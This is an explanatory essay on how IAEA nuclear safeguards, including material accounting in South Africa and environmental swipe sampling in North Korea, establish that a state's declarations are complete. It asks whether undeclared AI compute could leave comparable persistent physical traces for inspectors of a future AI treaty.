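# Physical traces of undeclared AI compute, compared with nuclear environmental sampling

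## What it means to certify that nothing is hidden

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to its terms. Any agreement that limited artificial intelligence (AI) would need it. Much of the checking would fall on computing hardware, since the most capable AI systems are developed in data centers that hold thousands of specialised processors. Suppose a state has joined such an agreement and handed over a list of its AI data centers. An inspector can visit each one, count the processors and compare the count with the declaration. Someone then has to judge whether the state left any data centers off the list.

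Every year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog in Vienna, assesses whether countries are hiding nuclear material. Its inspectors can use environmental sampling, which works because enriching uranium or separating plutonium scatters microscopic particles. A cotton cloth wiped along a wall can pick up these particles years later, and a laboratory can then measure their isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass) to work out what happened in the room. Whether AI computing leaves comparable traces has become a practical question in 2026, as arms-control researchers draft inspection schemes for an AI treaty. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with site visits when something looks wrong.

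An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Operators wire thousands of them into a cluster to share one job. People who draft AI agreements are most concerned with training, in which the cluster adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick for other chips, can do roughly 10^15 of these a second at the precision common in training. So 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10^25 FLOP.

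### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An inspector tests correctness by going to the listed places and measuring what is there, but testing completeness requires evidence about everywhere else in the country.

The IAEA has to check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Its safeguards rest on agreements with individual states and use accounting, inspection and analysis to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In its training slides, the IAEA links correctness to the finding that a state has not diverted declared material, and completeness to the absence of undeclared material. The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary uses "undeclared" only for material or activities that a state had a duty to declare and did not. An AI agreement would also need to define what must be declared, perhaps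 by setting a number of chips per site, before anyone could call a data center undeclared.

### The broader conclusion

The IAEA's strongest finding about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities during the year. The IAEA draws this conclusion only when two agreements are in force.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its members without nuclear weapons, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including any the state has failed to declare. It therefore gives the IAEA the authority to check that a declaration is complete, but only limited tools for doing so. A second agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, adds more tools. The state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, and inspectors gain what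 the IAEA calls complementary access. They can visit other parts of a declared site, or further locations where they have a question to resolve, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. The protocol also provides for sampling across a wide area, but the IAEA may not ask a state for this until its Board of Governors has approved the method, so inspectors normally have to decide where to look before they take a swipe sample.

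The inspectors' findings go into a state evaluation, which combines three streams of information: the state's own reports and declarations; the results of the IAEA's inspections, measurements and accounting; and information from open sources and third parties, including other governments. The first two streams provide the great majority of the information, and the evaluators look for inconsistencies in all of it.

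The IAEA also considers what a state could do. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, a 2025 IAEA report, describes the method the agency now uses for states that already have the broader conclusion. A team assigned to each country lists the routes by which it could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. For the hidden steps, outside experts helped define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity, the approximate amount from which a weapon cannot be ruled out (8 kg of plutonium, for example). Routes that a state could finish within two years count as near term, and the agency inspects more when routes are shorter or materials are more sensitive. The team looks for hidden steps through complementary access and desk work at headquarters. An AI inspectorate would need its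 own version of the model facility, specifying the smallest hidden cluster worth worrying about and the weeks or months that cluster would need for a forbidden training run.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports three findings for each state that received the broader conclusion: no indication of diversion of declared material, no indication of undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". From these, the IAEA concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, but the IAEA is still evaluating possible undeclared activity, it omits the third finding and concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. A state without an Additional Protocol can get only this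 weaker conclusion, because the IAEA holds that it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activity without the protocol's tools.

For 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA had also reported 75 for 2024, and the figure for 2023 was 74.

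Many of the states that don't receive the IAEA's broader conclusion have given no cause for suspicion, but an absence of bad signs counts as evidence only when inspectors have had a fair chance to see them. In 2025 the IAEA found nothing in Ukraine to raise a proliferation concern, yet it could not draw the broader conclusion because the war kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared. In 2024 it drew no conclusion of any kind for 15 states with an outdated protocol meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. That protocol suspends the state's duty to submit an initial inventory and the IAEA's right to inspect.

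### A judgment from many sources

The IAEA reaches the broader conclusion by judging evidence from many sources; no laboratory issues it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals. A sample can contradict a declaration by itself, as swipes did in North Korea in 1992, but no number of clean samples can establish that a declaration is complete. The last step in the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* is therefore to decide whether any indication would, "in its judgement", constitute a safeguards concern. The glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible and that the aim is credible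 assurance.

Elementary probability makes the limits of "no indication" easier to see. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that a state has a hidden site, and let *d* be the chance that a search would find the site if it existed. If the search raises no false alarms and turns up nothing, the chance that a hidden site exists falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 10 percent and a search finds nothing, the figure falls to about 1 percent if the search would catch nine hidden sites in ten, but only to about 8 percent if it would catch two in ten. The report to the outside world could read the same in both cases. Physical traces matter because they raise *d*, and a lasting trace raises it even for an inspector who arrives late.

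The formula does not determine what value of *d* is good enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this point with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgments, not seismologists' calculations, about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides had other differences, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive checking.

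Daley then imagines an AI agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on chips covered by the deal. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. Daley's main worry is that every added measure of assurance may also expose secrets. The agreement would also need a way to find chips missing from both sides' inventories, because those chips produce no records for the secretariat to compare.

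### What a trace would have to do

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the tools the IAEA uses in state evaluation, and judged whether each counterpart was feasible technically, institutionally, politically and in the near future. Of the three discussed at length, Krawec rated a shared database of open-source information high, because independent researchers could build one without anybody's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI developers was rated medium, and an itemised inventory of the hardware in each data center was rated low because no body has the power to demand it.

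These ratings measure how easily someone could set up a tool, not how well it would expose a hidden site. Krawec accepts that the database would be incomplete, and a government that is hiding a data center will try to keep it out of the news. The other two tools are declarations, so they raise the same question of completeness. None of the three is a physical measurement that an inspector could make without relying on the operator's word.

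Environmental sampling is such a measurement, and it works because nuclear processing leaves a persistent signature. A persistent signature is a physical trace that an activity cannot avoid leaving, that points to that activity, and that an inspector can still detect after the activity has stopped. An operating signature, such as heat, noise or power drawn from the grid, lasts only while the equipment runs. Five tests determine whether a trace could serve the same purpose as a swipe sample.

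- The activity cannot avoid leaving it. If a careful operator can prevent the trace, an inspector who finds none has learned little.
- It points to one activity. A building full of servers uses a lot of electricity whether it trains a model or streams films.
- It spreads beyond the equipment. A mark on a machine leaves when the machine does, while dust stays behind in the cracks of the floor.
- It outlasts the activity, by years if possible, because negotiations over access can take that long.
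- It is hard to remove or forge. Forgery covers two cases: an operator who fakes an innocent explanation, and a rival who plants evidence of guilt.

The second test needs particular care with AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, where previously they had to determine whether a substance was present. Uranium is an intermediate case. The same type of centrifuge can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but the isotope proportions in a stray particle show how far the uranium was enriched. For an AI agreement with a threshold in FLOP, the equivalent would be a trace that showed how much computing a cluster had done and for what purpose.

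A piece of evidence can fail several of these tests and still be useful, and inspectors have sometimes had to work largely without traces. When South Africa opened its former weapons programme to the IAEA in the early 1990s, inspectors relied heavily on records of how much uranium had gone in and how much had come out, and checked whether the difference made sense.

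## South Africa: accounting for a finished nuclear programme

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September and sent the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material on 30 October. By then its engineers had taken apart six nuclear weapons and an unfinished seventh. They melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC). The last batch arrived on the night of 5 September, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that ran the dismantling.

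The inventory listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The government did not explain why it had made the material. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) recalls that outside observers correctly inferred the reason. Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, took part in the later inspections.

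Stumpf defends the silence on legal grounds. He argues that the treaty binds a state only from the day it joins, and that the IAEA's members had asked about South Africa's material and facilities, which did not oblige the country to describe a project it had already ended. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons on 24 March 1993.

Inspectors had started work 16 months before that speech. In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, had asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, calls this inspection work the only practical attempt to check how much fissile material (plutonium or HEU) an enrichment programme had made while outside international safeguards (VERTIC, 2021).

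### Feed, product and tails

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant sorts the atoms into two streams: a product with more uranium-235, and a much larger leftover stream with less, called tails or depleted uranium. Sorting neither creates nor destroys atoms, so two equations hold:

*F* = *P* + *W*

*F* × *f* = *P* × *p* + *W* × *w*

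The capital letters are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails (the waste stream), and the small letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. An inspector who knows how much uranium went in and what the tails contain can work out the product without seeing it. If a state made extra HEU and hid it, the plant must have used extra feed or left less uranium-235 in the tails than the records show.

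Safeguards accountants apply the same reasoning to any place that holds nuclear material. For each accounting period they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

With perfect measurements and no theft, MUF would be zero. In a real plant it usually isn't, because every scale and assay has some error and uranium sticks in pipes and filters. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add:

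σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing)

Here σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of an error. A MUF several times larger than its σ needs an explanation. A MUF close to zero does not rule out a real loss, since measurement errors could be masking it.

Inspectors measure possible losses in significant quantities. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so accounting cannot rule out a loss of that size. If the 1 percent is a standard deviation, even larger losses could be missed. To limit false alarms to one in every twenty years without a loss, the alarm threshold has to be about 130 kg, and a loss would have to reach about 260 kg to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the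 alarm.

Closing the books every month helps a little. Each month's error is then about 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel and total about 23 kg for the year. But a badly calibrated instrument produces the same error every month, and twelve such errors still add up to 80 kg.

South Africa's programme was much smaller than this. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that it made about 990 kg of HEU with an average enrichment of 68 percent. That HEU contained about 670 kg of uranium-235, or 27 significant quantities, so a 4 percent error in the total could hide one significant quantity.

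### Two balances that did not close

All the HEU came from a pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. The plant used a South African process that passed uranium hexafluoride gas, mixed with hydrogen, through vortex tubes. It produced HEU from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of almost two years after the two gases reacted in August 1979. A larger, semi-commercial plant later made low-enriched fuel for the Koeberg power station.

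The AEC first offered the IAEA the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient, so the AEC agreed to add the accounting records of both plants, the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980, a history of uranium flows including imports, and its own past calculations of MUF. A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, but the AEC happened to have kept many that went back to the mid-1970s.

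The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the inspectors calculated the uranium-235 balance of each plant and found an "apparent discrepancy" in both. They thought poor accounting might explain it. The AEC had measured its enriched product by the standards of the time, but it had no formal programme for checking its measurements of the tails, because the plant's managers saw little financial value in them.

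The inspectors left the AEC's own MUF figures out of their evaluation. The AEC's accountants had produced them for financial audits, without suitable instruments for measuring the uranium held up inside the equipment, and managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain the condensers.

Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, assumes that the pilot plant's tails contained 0.46 percent uranium-235. If so, a rough calculation suggests that making 990 kg of HEU at 68 percent would have left about 265 tonnes of tails. Recording their content as 0.47 percent would overstate the uranium-235 in them by about 26.5 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity.

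Team members visited South Africa four more times over the following year. They reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown with the AEC's staff, and the discrepancy at the pilot plant shrank. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output was consistent with its feed. The discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant was still unresolved. The team had given that plant lower priority because it was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

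The IAEA did not say in either report how large the discrepancies were. One of the inspectors was later less positive about the balance in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, a United States government laboratory. As the inspector remembered it, no uranium-235 balance was possible, because nearly all the material was in the tails and the South Africans had hauled them away. A second method, which depended less heavily on the tails, provides better evidence that the HEU declaration was complete.

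### What the plant could have made

Enriching uranium takes effort, and engineers measure that effort as separative work. They first give uranium of any enrichment *x* a value:

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)]

The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

separative work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

When masses are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU). A plant's equipment and running time limit how many SWU it can deliver, and therefore how much HEU it can make.

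With tails of 0.46 percent, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes about 166 SWU and 369 kg of natural uranium. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the pilot plant averaged 10,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough for 60 to 90 kg of this enriched uranium. If the tails really contained 0.50 percent, the same kilogram would need 19 percent more feed but only 4 percent less work. An estimate based on separative work is therefore much less sensitive than one based on feed to errors in the tails assay, the quantity the AEC had measured worst.

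To make such an estimate, the inspectors had to find out how the plant had run. Its records covered which stages were available and when, the operating conditions, the electricity used, and the material that went in and came out. The inspector in the oral history used these records and a hand calculator to reconstruct 15 years of operation. Some uranium had been lost to chemical reactions peculiar to the plant's gas mixture and building materials. AEC scientists who had worked on that problem explained it to the team. Before learning how much HEU South Africa had declared, the inspector estimated how much the plant could reasonably have produced. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that the amounts the plant could have produced were consistent with the declaration.

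Albright's figures allow a crude version of the same check. Making 990 kg of HEU at 68 percent would take about 117,000 SWU, or about 11,700 SWU a year over the roughly ten years the plant produced HEU. That is within the range above. This is only weak confirmation, because Nuclear Weapon Archive takes its numbers from an earlier study by Albright and colleagues.

To check for forgery, the IAEA took sample pages out of South Africa and gave them to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink. Inspectors told PNNL that the agencies all confirmed the dates. The inspector who worked through the logs had come to recognise the habits of individual operators and had never doubted that the logs were genuine. A forger would also have had to make 15 years of electricity data, transfer records and production logs agree with one another.

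The team then had to establish where the HEU had gone. The AEC had supplied it to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons, and the inspectors compared the two organisations' records of transfers. They concluded that Armscor had returned all of it before the safeguards agreement took effect. Albright estimates that the weapons programme received about 478 kg, of which about 385 kg went into the seven weapon cores, 88 kg became scrap for recycling and 6 kg was lost.

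Albright's estimates for the whole programme also balance. Of the 990 kg produced, the AEC blended almost 170 kg into low-enriched reactor fuel, and about 10 kg was lost in processing for weapons and research-reactor fuel. That leaves about 810 kg, and Albright estimates the 1991 stock at somewhat more than 800 kg.

The records for other materials were much less complete. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went to the weapons programme, because both treated the uranium as ordinary metal. The government had also destroyed most of the classified weapons documents by 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's speech. The inspectors could still trace the HEU because its accounts survived.

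### What South Africa allowed

After the speech, South Africa gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the former weapons programme, and offered access to other places case by case. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA's team, remembered the terms as "anytime, anyplace". According to Kelley, the government granted every request. By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions and carried out more than 150 inspections. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) credits this access with enabling the IAEA to reconstruct what South Africa had done.

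The two sides agreed to keep the weapons' delivery systems and the programme's foreign suppliers off limits. Kelley writes that these limits did not get in the way, but the secrecy about suppliers left a gap in the accounts. South Africa had imported uranium outside safeguards, and because the AEC withheld the shipping documents, the inspectors could not compare its import figures with the sellers' paperwork. They analysed samples and found no evidence that imported low-enriched uranium had gone into the enrichment plants. This mattered because a plant that starts with low-enriched uranium can make much more HEU with the same separative work.

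Environmental sampling played almost no part in the result. Inspectors once unexpectedly found HEU at a firing site, which could have indicated a secret experiment with weapon material. They traced it to cross-contamination in a workshop where staff had handled both HEU and natural uranium.

In 1992 inspectors visited an air force target range at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, and saw a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as a store and workshop. They took samples in and around it and found no evidence of a nuclear test. No device had been tested there, but South Africa had sunk two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for an underground test. Stumpf mentions that it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987, and this was probably the building the inspectors visited. An unused shaft leaves no radioactive traces, so the inspectors could not tell from clean samples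 whether they were at a workshop or a prepared test site.

Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the IAEA's 1992 report mentioned no indication of a weapons programme. Perricos later said that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself if de Klerk had not, because South Africa had far more HEU than its research reactor could justify. Inspectors could tell from the accounts that a declared quantity was plausible, and even that it was suspiciously large, but they still needed the government to tell them what it had built.

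### How long it took

The IAEA settled the main question about HEU in September 1993, less than two years after its first inspection. Kelley dates the official end of work on the initial inventory to 1995. The IAEA did not draw the broader conclusion until its statement for 2010.

South Africa's governor at the IAEA said in *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* that nearly 18 years passed between the end of the weapons programme and that conclusion, and he took the delay as a sign of thoroughness. Part of the delay had a legal cause, since the conclusion requires an Additional Protocol and South Africa did not adopt one until September 2002.

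Waste took up much of the remaining time. Thousands of drums of contaminated filters, scrap and depleted uranium stood on a hill at Pelindaba, and inspectors had to get past cobras and pythons to sample the back rows at random. Kelley reports that measuring some of the HEU waste took until 2012, two years after the broader conclusion. According to Albright, the work on the drums slightly increased the declared stock. Strictly speaking, the 1991 inventory was therefore incomplete, although the IAEA had reported in 1992 that it found no evidence of this. The amounts were small, and Kelley considers them an accounting problem that never raised concern about a revived weapons programme.

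Anyone outside the IAEA would find it hard to repeat the check. Kelley writes that the agency lost its files on day-to-day operations in South Africa in the late 1990s, and that some of them were found in 2008 and then shredded.

### Material that never entered the books

Suppose South Africa had secretly built a second enrichment plant. If it had fed the plant with uranium from the AEC's declared stock, the AEC's accounts would have shown uranium missing. But if the uranium had gone straight from a mine to the hidden plant, it would not have appeared in any of the four terms of the MUF formula, and the declared plants' accounts could have balanced exactly. The capacity estimate would not have revealed the hidden plant either, because it covered only the plant that the inspectors knew about.

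The uranium that South Africa extracted from its gold-mine ore was a possible source of such feed. The safeguards agreement did not require the government to list ore concentrate, or the plants that made it, in the initial inventory. Inspectors visited one of these plants, near Johannesburg, but not a smaller one at Phalaborwa. Nothing suggests that South Africa misused either plant, and the IAEA had no information pointing to an undeclared facility. The uranium accounts could not be used to determine whether one existed, so the IAEA based its confidence that there was none on the access it had and the absence of contrary reports.

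Iraq had already shown how a state could exploit this gap. It too had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected what it declared while a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim secretly produced large amounts of refined uranium ore. Kelley writes that the United States knew about this before it bombed the plant in January 1991, but the IAEA did not. Baker's review of nuclear verification, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), found that the older safeguards system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

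An inspectorate could do the same with AI chips by subtracting the number declared from the number made, but it would miss any chips left out of its production figures. To find those chips, inspectors need evidence from outside those figures, such as the dust that contradicted North Korea's declaration in 1992.

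## North Korea, 1992: dust that contradicted a declaration

Inspectors first used dust in this way in Iraq in 1991. Besides Al Qaim, they had missed Iraq's effort to enrich uranium for a weapon, even though some of the prototype equipment was at the same sites as the civilian facilities that the IAEA regularly visited. The agreement that ended the Gulf War opened any suspected nuclear site to inspection, but before the inspectors arrived, Iraq removed the most incriminating machines and invented cover stories for the rest.

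With little equipment left to examine, the inspectors turned to swipes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the United States Congress, counts 464 samples of non-nuclear material from the first eight inspections, including soil, plants and building materials as well as swipes. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016), an article in the IAEA's magazine, reports that swipes at one bombed facility picked up uranium at every level from depleted to highly enriched. Some of the uranium contained so little uranium-235 that only lasers or electromagnets could have separated it. No one believed that Iraq was ahead of Western laser developers. Experts also took a while to accept that Iraq had revived electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then quickly replaced because it was so inefficient. Iraq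 admitted after three inspections that it had revived the method.

IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's programme. But the study adds that Iraq might have moved the secret work elsewhere if it had expected sampling. A separate site would have cost more, and satellites or informants might have been more likely to notice it.

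### One campaign, about 90 grams

A year later the IAEA used the same method to check a new declaration by North Korea. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. North Korea submitted this declaration, its initial report, on 4 May.

North Korea's main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, had a small reactor that had been running since 1986 and an unfinished building, 180 metres long and six storeys high, called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The equipment inside was for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel in acid and separating the plutonium from the uranium and radioactive waste. A North Korean diplomat said the laboratory was not a factory but "a small device for experimental purposes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director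 General, toured the building that month and said it would certainly count as a reprocessing plant once complete.

According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korea told the inspectors that it had separated plutonium in the building only once, in the spring of 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. It said that the rods had held about 130 grams of plutonium, and that the operators had recovered about 90 grams and lost the rest in the waste and equipment. Albright calculates that this would have taken about 70 of the reactor's nearly 8,000 rods. North Korea also said that its scientists had separated a few grams in 1975, in another laboratory, from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor. One significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is almost 90 times what North Korea said it had recovered in 1990.

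The inspectors sampled the plutonium product and the liquid waste, and swiped the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handled the purified plutonium. The operators agreed to provide the most radioactive waste but had no proper means of reaching it, and they told the IAEA that some of them received excessive doses while improvising. Laboratories in the United States, Austria and elsewhere in Europe analysed the samples.

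The results began to conflict with the declaration in July 1992. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium product did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the product and waste were inconsistent with a single reprocessing campaign. Albright gives more detail, including evidence from the swipes that North Korea had separated plutonium in three different years.

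### Why the dust was there

Handling solid nuclear material breaks off tiny particles, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that some pass through even the finest ventilation filters. Fluids under pressure seep past valves and pump seals. In an enrichment plant, escaping uranium hexafluoride gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid grains. Because the gas can leak at any stage, the grains may range from depleted uranium to the highest enrichment the plant has reached. In a reprocessing plant, workers turn the purified plutonium solution into a solid oxide, so the glove boxes at the end of the process are a good place to take swipe samples.

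Grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across drift on air currents and settle on walls, ledges and equipment. People also carry them into corridors and neighbouring rooms, so inspectors can often collect enough there for analysis without entering the process area. Even thorough washing is unlikely to remove them all. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's Environmental Sample Laboratory, told Dixit that a nuclear facility is like a kitchen, where some speck remains however much one cleans, a claim later tested in Iran and Syria.

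Traces are harder to detect from outside a building. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small, carefully built enrichment plant with high-efficiency filters could be quite difficult to detect from its emissions. It judged indoor swipes the most effective form of environmental monitoring, but noted that national intelligence agencies can rarely take them.

### What the isotopes record

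Uranium is common in rock, soil and building materials, so finding some on a swipe proves nothing. Inspectors in Iraq sampled one building whose concrete contained 25 parts per million of uranium, close to the level of usable ore. The useful evidence is the proportion of isotopes. Natural uranium is 0.72 percent uranium-235 almost everywhere on Earth, and ordinary chemistry barely changes that share, because isotopes of the same element react in nearly the same way. A grain with 60 percent uranium-235 must have come from an enrichment plant, although not necessarily one nearby.

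Uranium-236, one of the rarer isotopes, forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its presence shows that the uranium has been through a reactor. The proportion of uranium-234, another rarer isotope, can help identify the enrichment method.

Plutonium is almost absent from nature, so the background analysts must allow for comes mainly from atmospheric bomb tests and, in some places, the Chernobyl accident. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, and some of that becomes plutonium-241. The share of plutonium-240 therefore indicates how heavily the operators irradiated the fuel.

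Engineers measure irradiation as burn-up, the megawatt-days of heat produced by each tonne of fuel. Albright's figures for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon show that fuel with a higher burn-up contains more plutonium, and that a larger share of that plutonium is plutonium-240.

| Burn-up (megawatt-days per tonne) | Plutonium-240 as share of all plutonium | Plutonium per tonne of fuel |
|---|---|---|
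| 300–330 | 2.25–2.5% | 0.27–0.30 kg |
| 400 | about 3% | about 0.35 kg |
| 600 | 4.3% | about 0.5 kg |
| 800 | 5.6% | about 0.7 kg |

The plutonium in the IAEA's samples from Yongbyon contained about 2.25 to 2.5 percent plutonium-240. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and so must have contained more plutonium.

The plutonium in the waste and glove boxes at Yongbyon also had a different share of plutonium-240 from the product that North Korea had presented. Reprocessing separates elements chemically but does not separate the isotopes of plutonium, so the product and waste from a single batch of fuel should have the same isotopic proportions. The difference implied that the operators had processed other fuel as well.

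### From a cloth to an isotope ratio

A sampling kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and sealable bags. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, replaces the name of the country and site with a code. It then screens each swipe with gamma rays and X-rays and sends many of them to partner laboratories. Analysts there use mass spectrometers, which give atoms an electric charge and, in the usual design, pass them through a magnetic field. Lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the instrument can count each isotope separately.

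In bulk analysis, the laboratory typically burns the swipe to ash, dissolves the ash and measures all the uranium or plutonium together. In particle analysis, it finds grains and measures them one at a time.

Suppose a swipe picks up 10 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of natural uranium from ordinary dust, along with a single one-micrometre grain of uranium oxide enriched to 90 percent. The grain holds about 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium, of which 4.5 are uranium-235. The natural uranium contains 72 picograms of uranium-235. Bulk analysis would find 76.5 picograms of uranium-235 in a total of 10,005, or 0.76 percent, which looks like very slightly enriched uranium. With a hundred times more natural uranium on the cloth, the average would be about 0.72 percent, and the grain's effect on it would be smaller than the measurement error. Particle analysis would measure the grain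 at 90 percent in both cases, as long as the analyst found it.

In the 1990s a United States Air Force laboratory found such grains by fixing the dust to clear plastic and putting it in a reactor. Uranium and plutonium atoms split and left tracks in the plastic. Analysts looked for the tracks under a microscope to decide which grains to pick out. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* describes the newer method used at the European Union's laboratory in Karlsruhe. A large mass spectrometer locates uranium grains among millions of dust particles and estimates their enrichment. Analysts then aim a fine beam at selected grains and measure all their uranium isotopes. The whole process can take less than 24 hours.

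The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* puts the detection limit below one trillionth of a gram, less than a fifth of the uranium in the grain above. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment listed requirements of 5 million uranium atoms to detect the element and 5 billion for a full isotopic analysis. The grain above has about 13 billion, enough for either.

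The IAEA calls bulk analysis the more sensitive method, while the Office of Technology Assessment says particle analysis is. They seem to mean different things by "sensitive". Bulk analysis measures everything on the cloth together, so it can measure a very small total, but particle analysis is better at finding one unusual grain among many ordinary ones.

### Dating the plutonium

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Americium is a different element, so reprocessing removes it along with the waste. Freshly purified plutonium has almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. If *t* is the number of years since separation, the ratio of the two isotopes is

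americium-241 / plutonium-241 = *e*^(*λt*) − 1

where *λ* is ln 2 / 14.3, or 0.0485 a year. The americium itself decays so slowly, with a half-life of more than 400 years, that the formula can ignore it. The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. To date a sample, the analyst turns the formula round:

*t* = ln(1 + ratio) / *λ*

The calculation does not depend on the starting quantity of plutonium, so the analyst does not need to know how much the plant produced or what fraction of it reached the cloth. However, plutonium-241 and americium-241 have the same mass number, and an ordinary mass spectrometer cannot easily tell them apart. A chemist has to separate the two elements first, or measure the americium by its radiation.

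If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, every swipe from the glove boxes should have had a ratio of about 0.10 in the spring of 1992. Plutonium separated a year earlier would have had a ratio of 0.16, and plutonium separated a year later 0.05. Albright reports that the IAEA's measurements were consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

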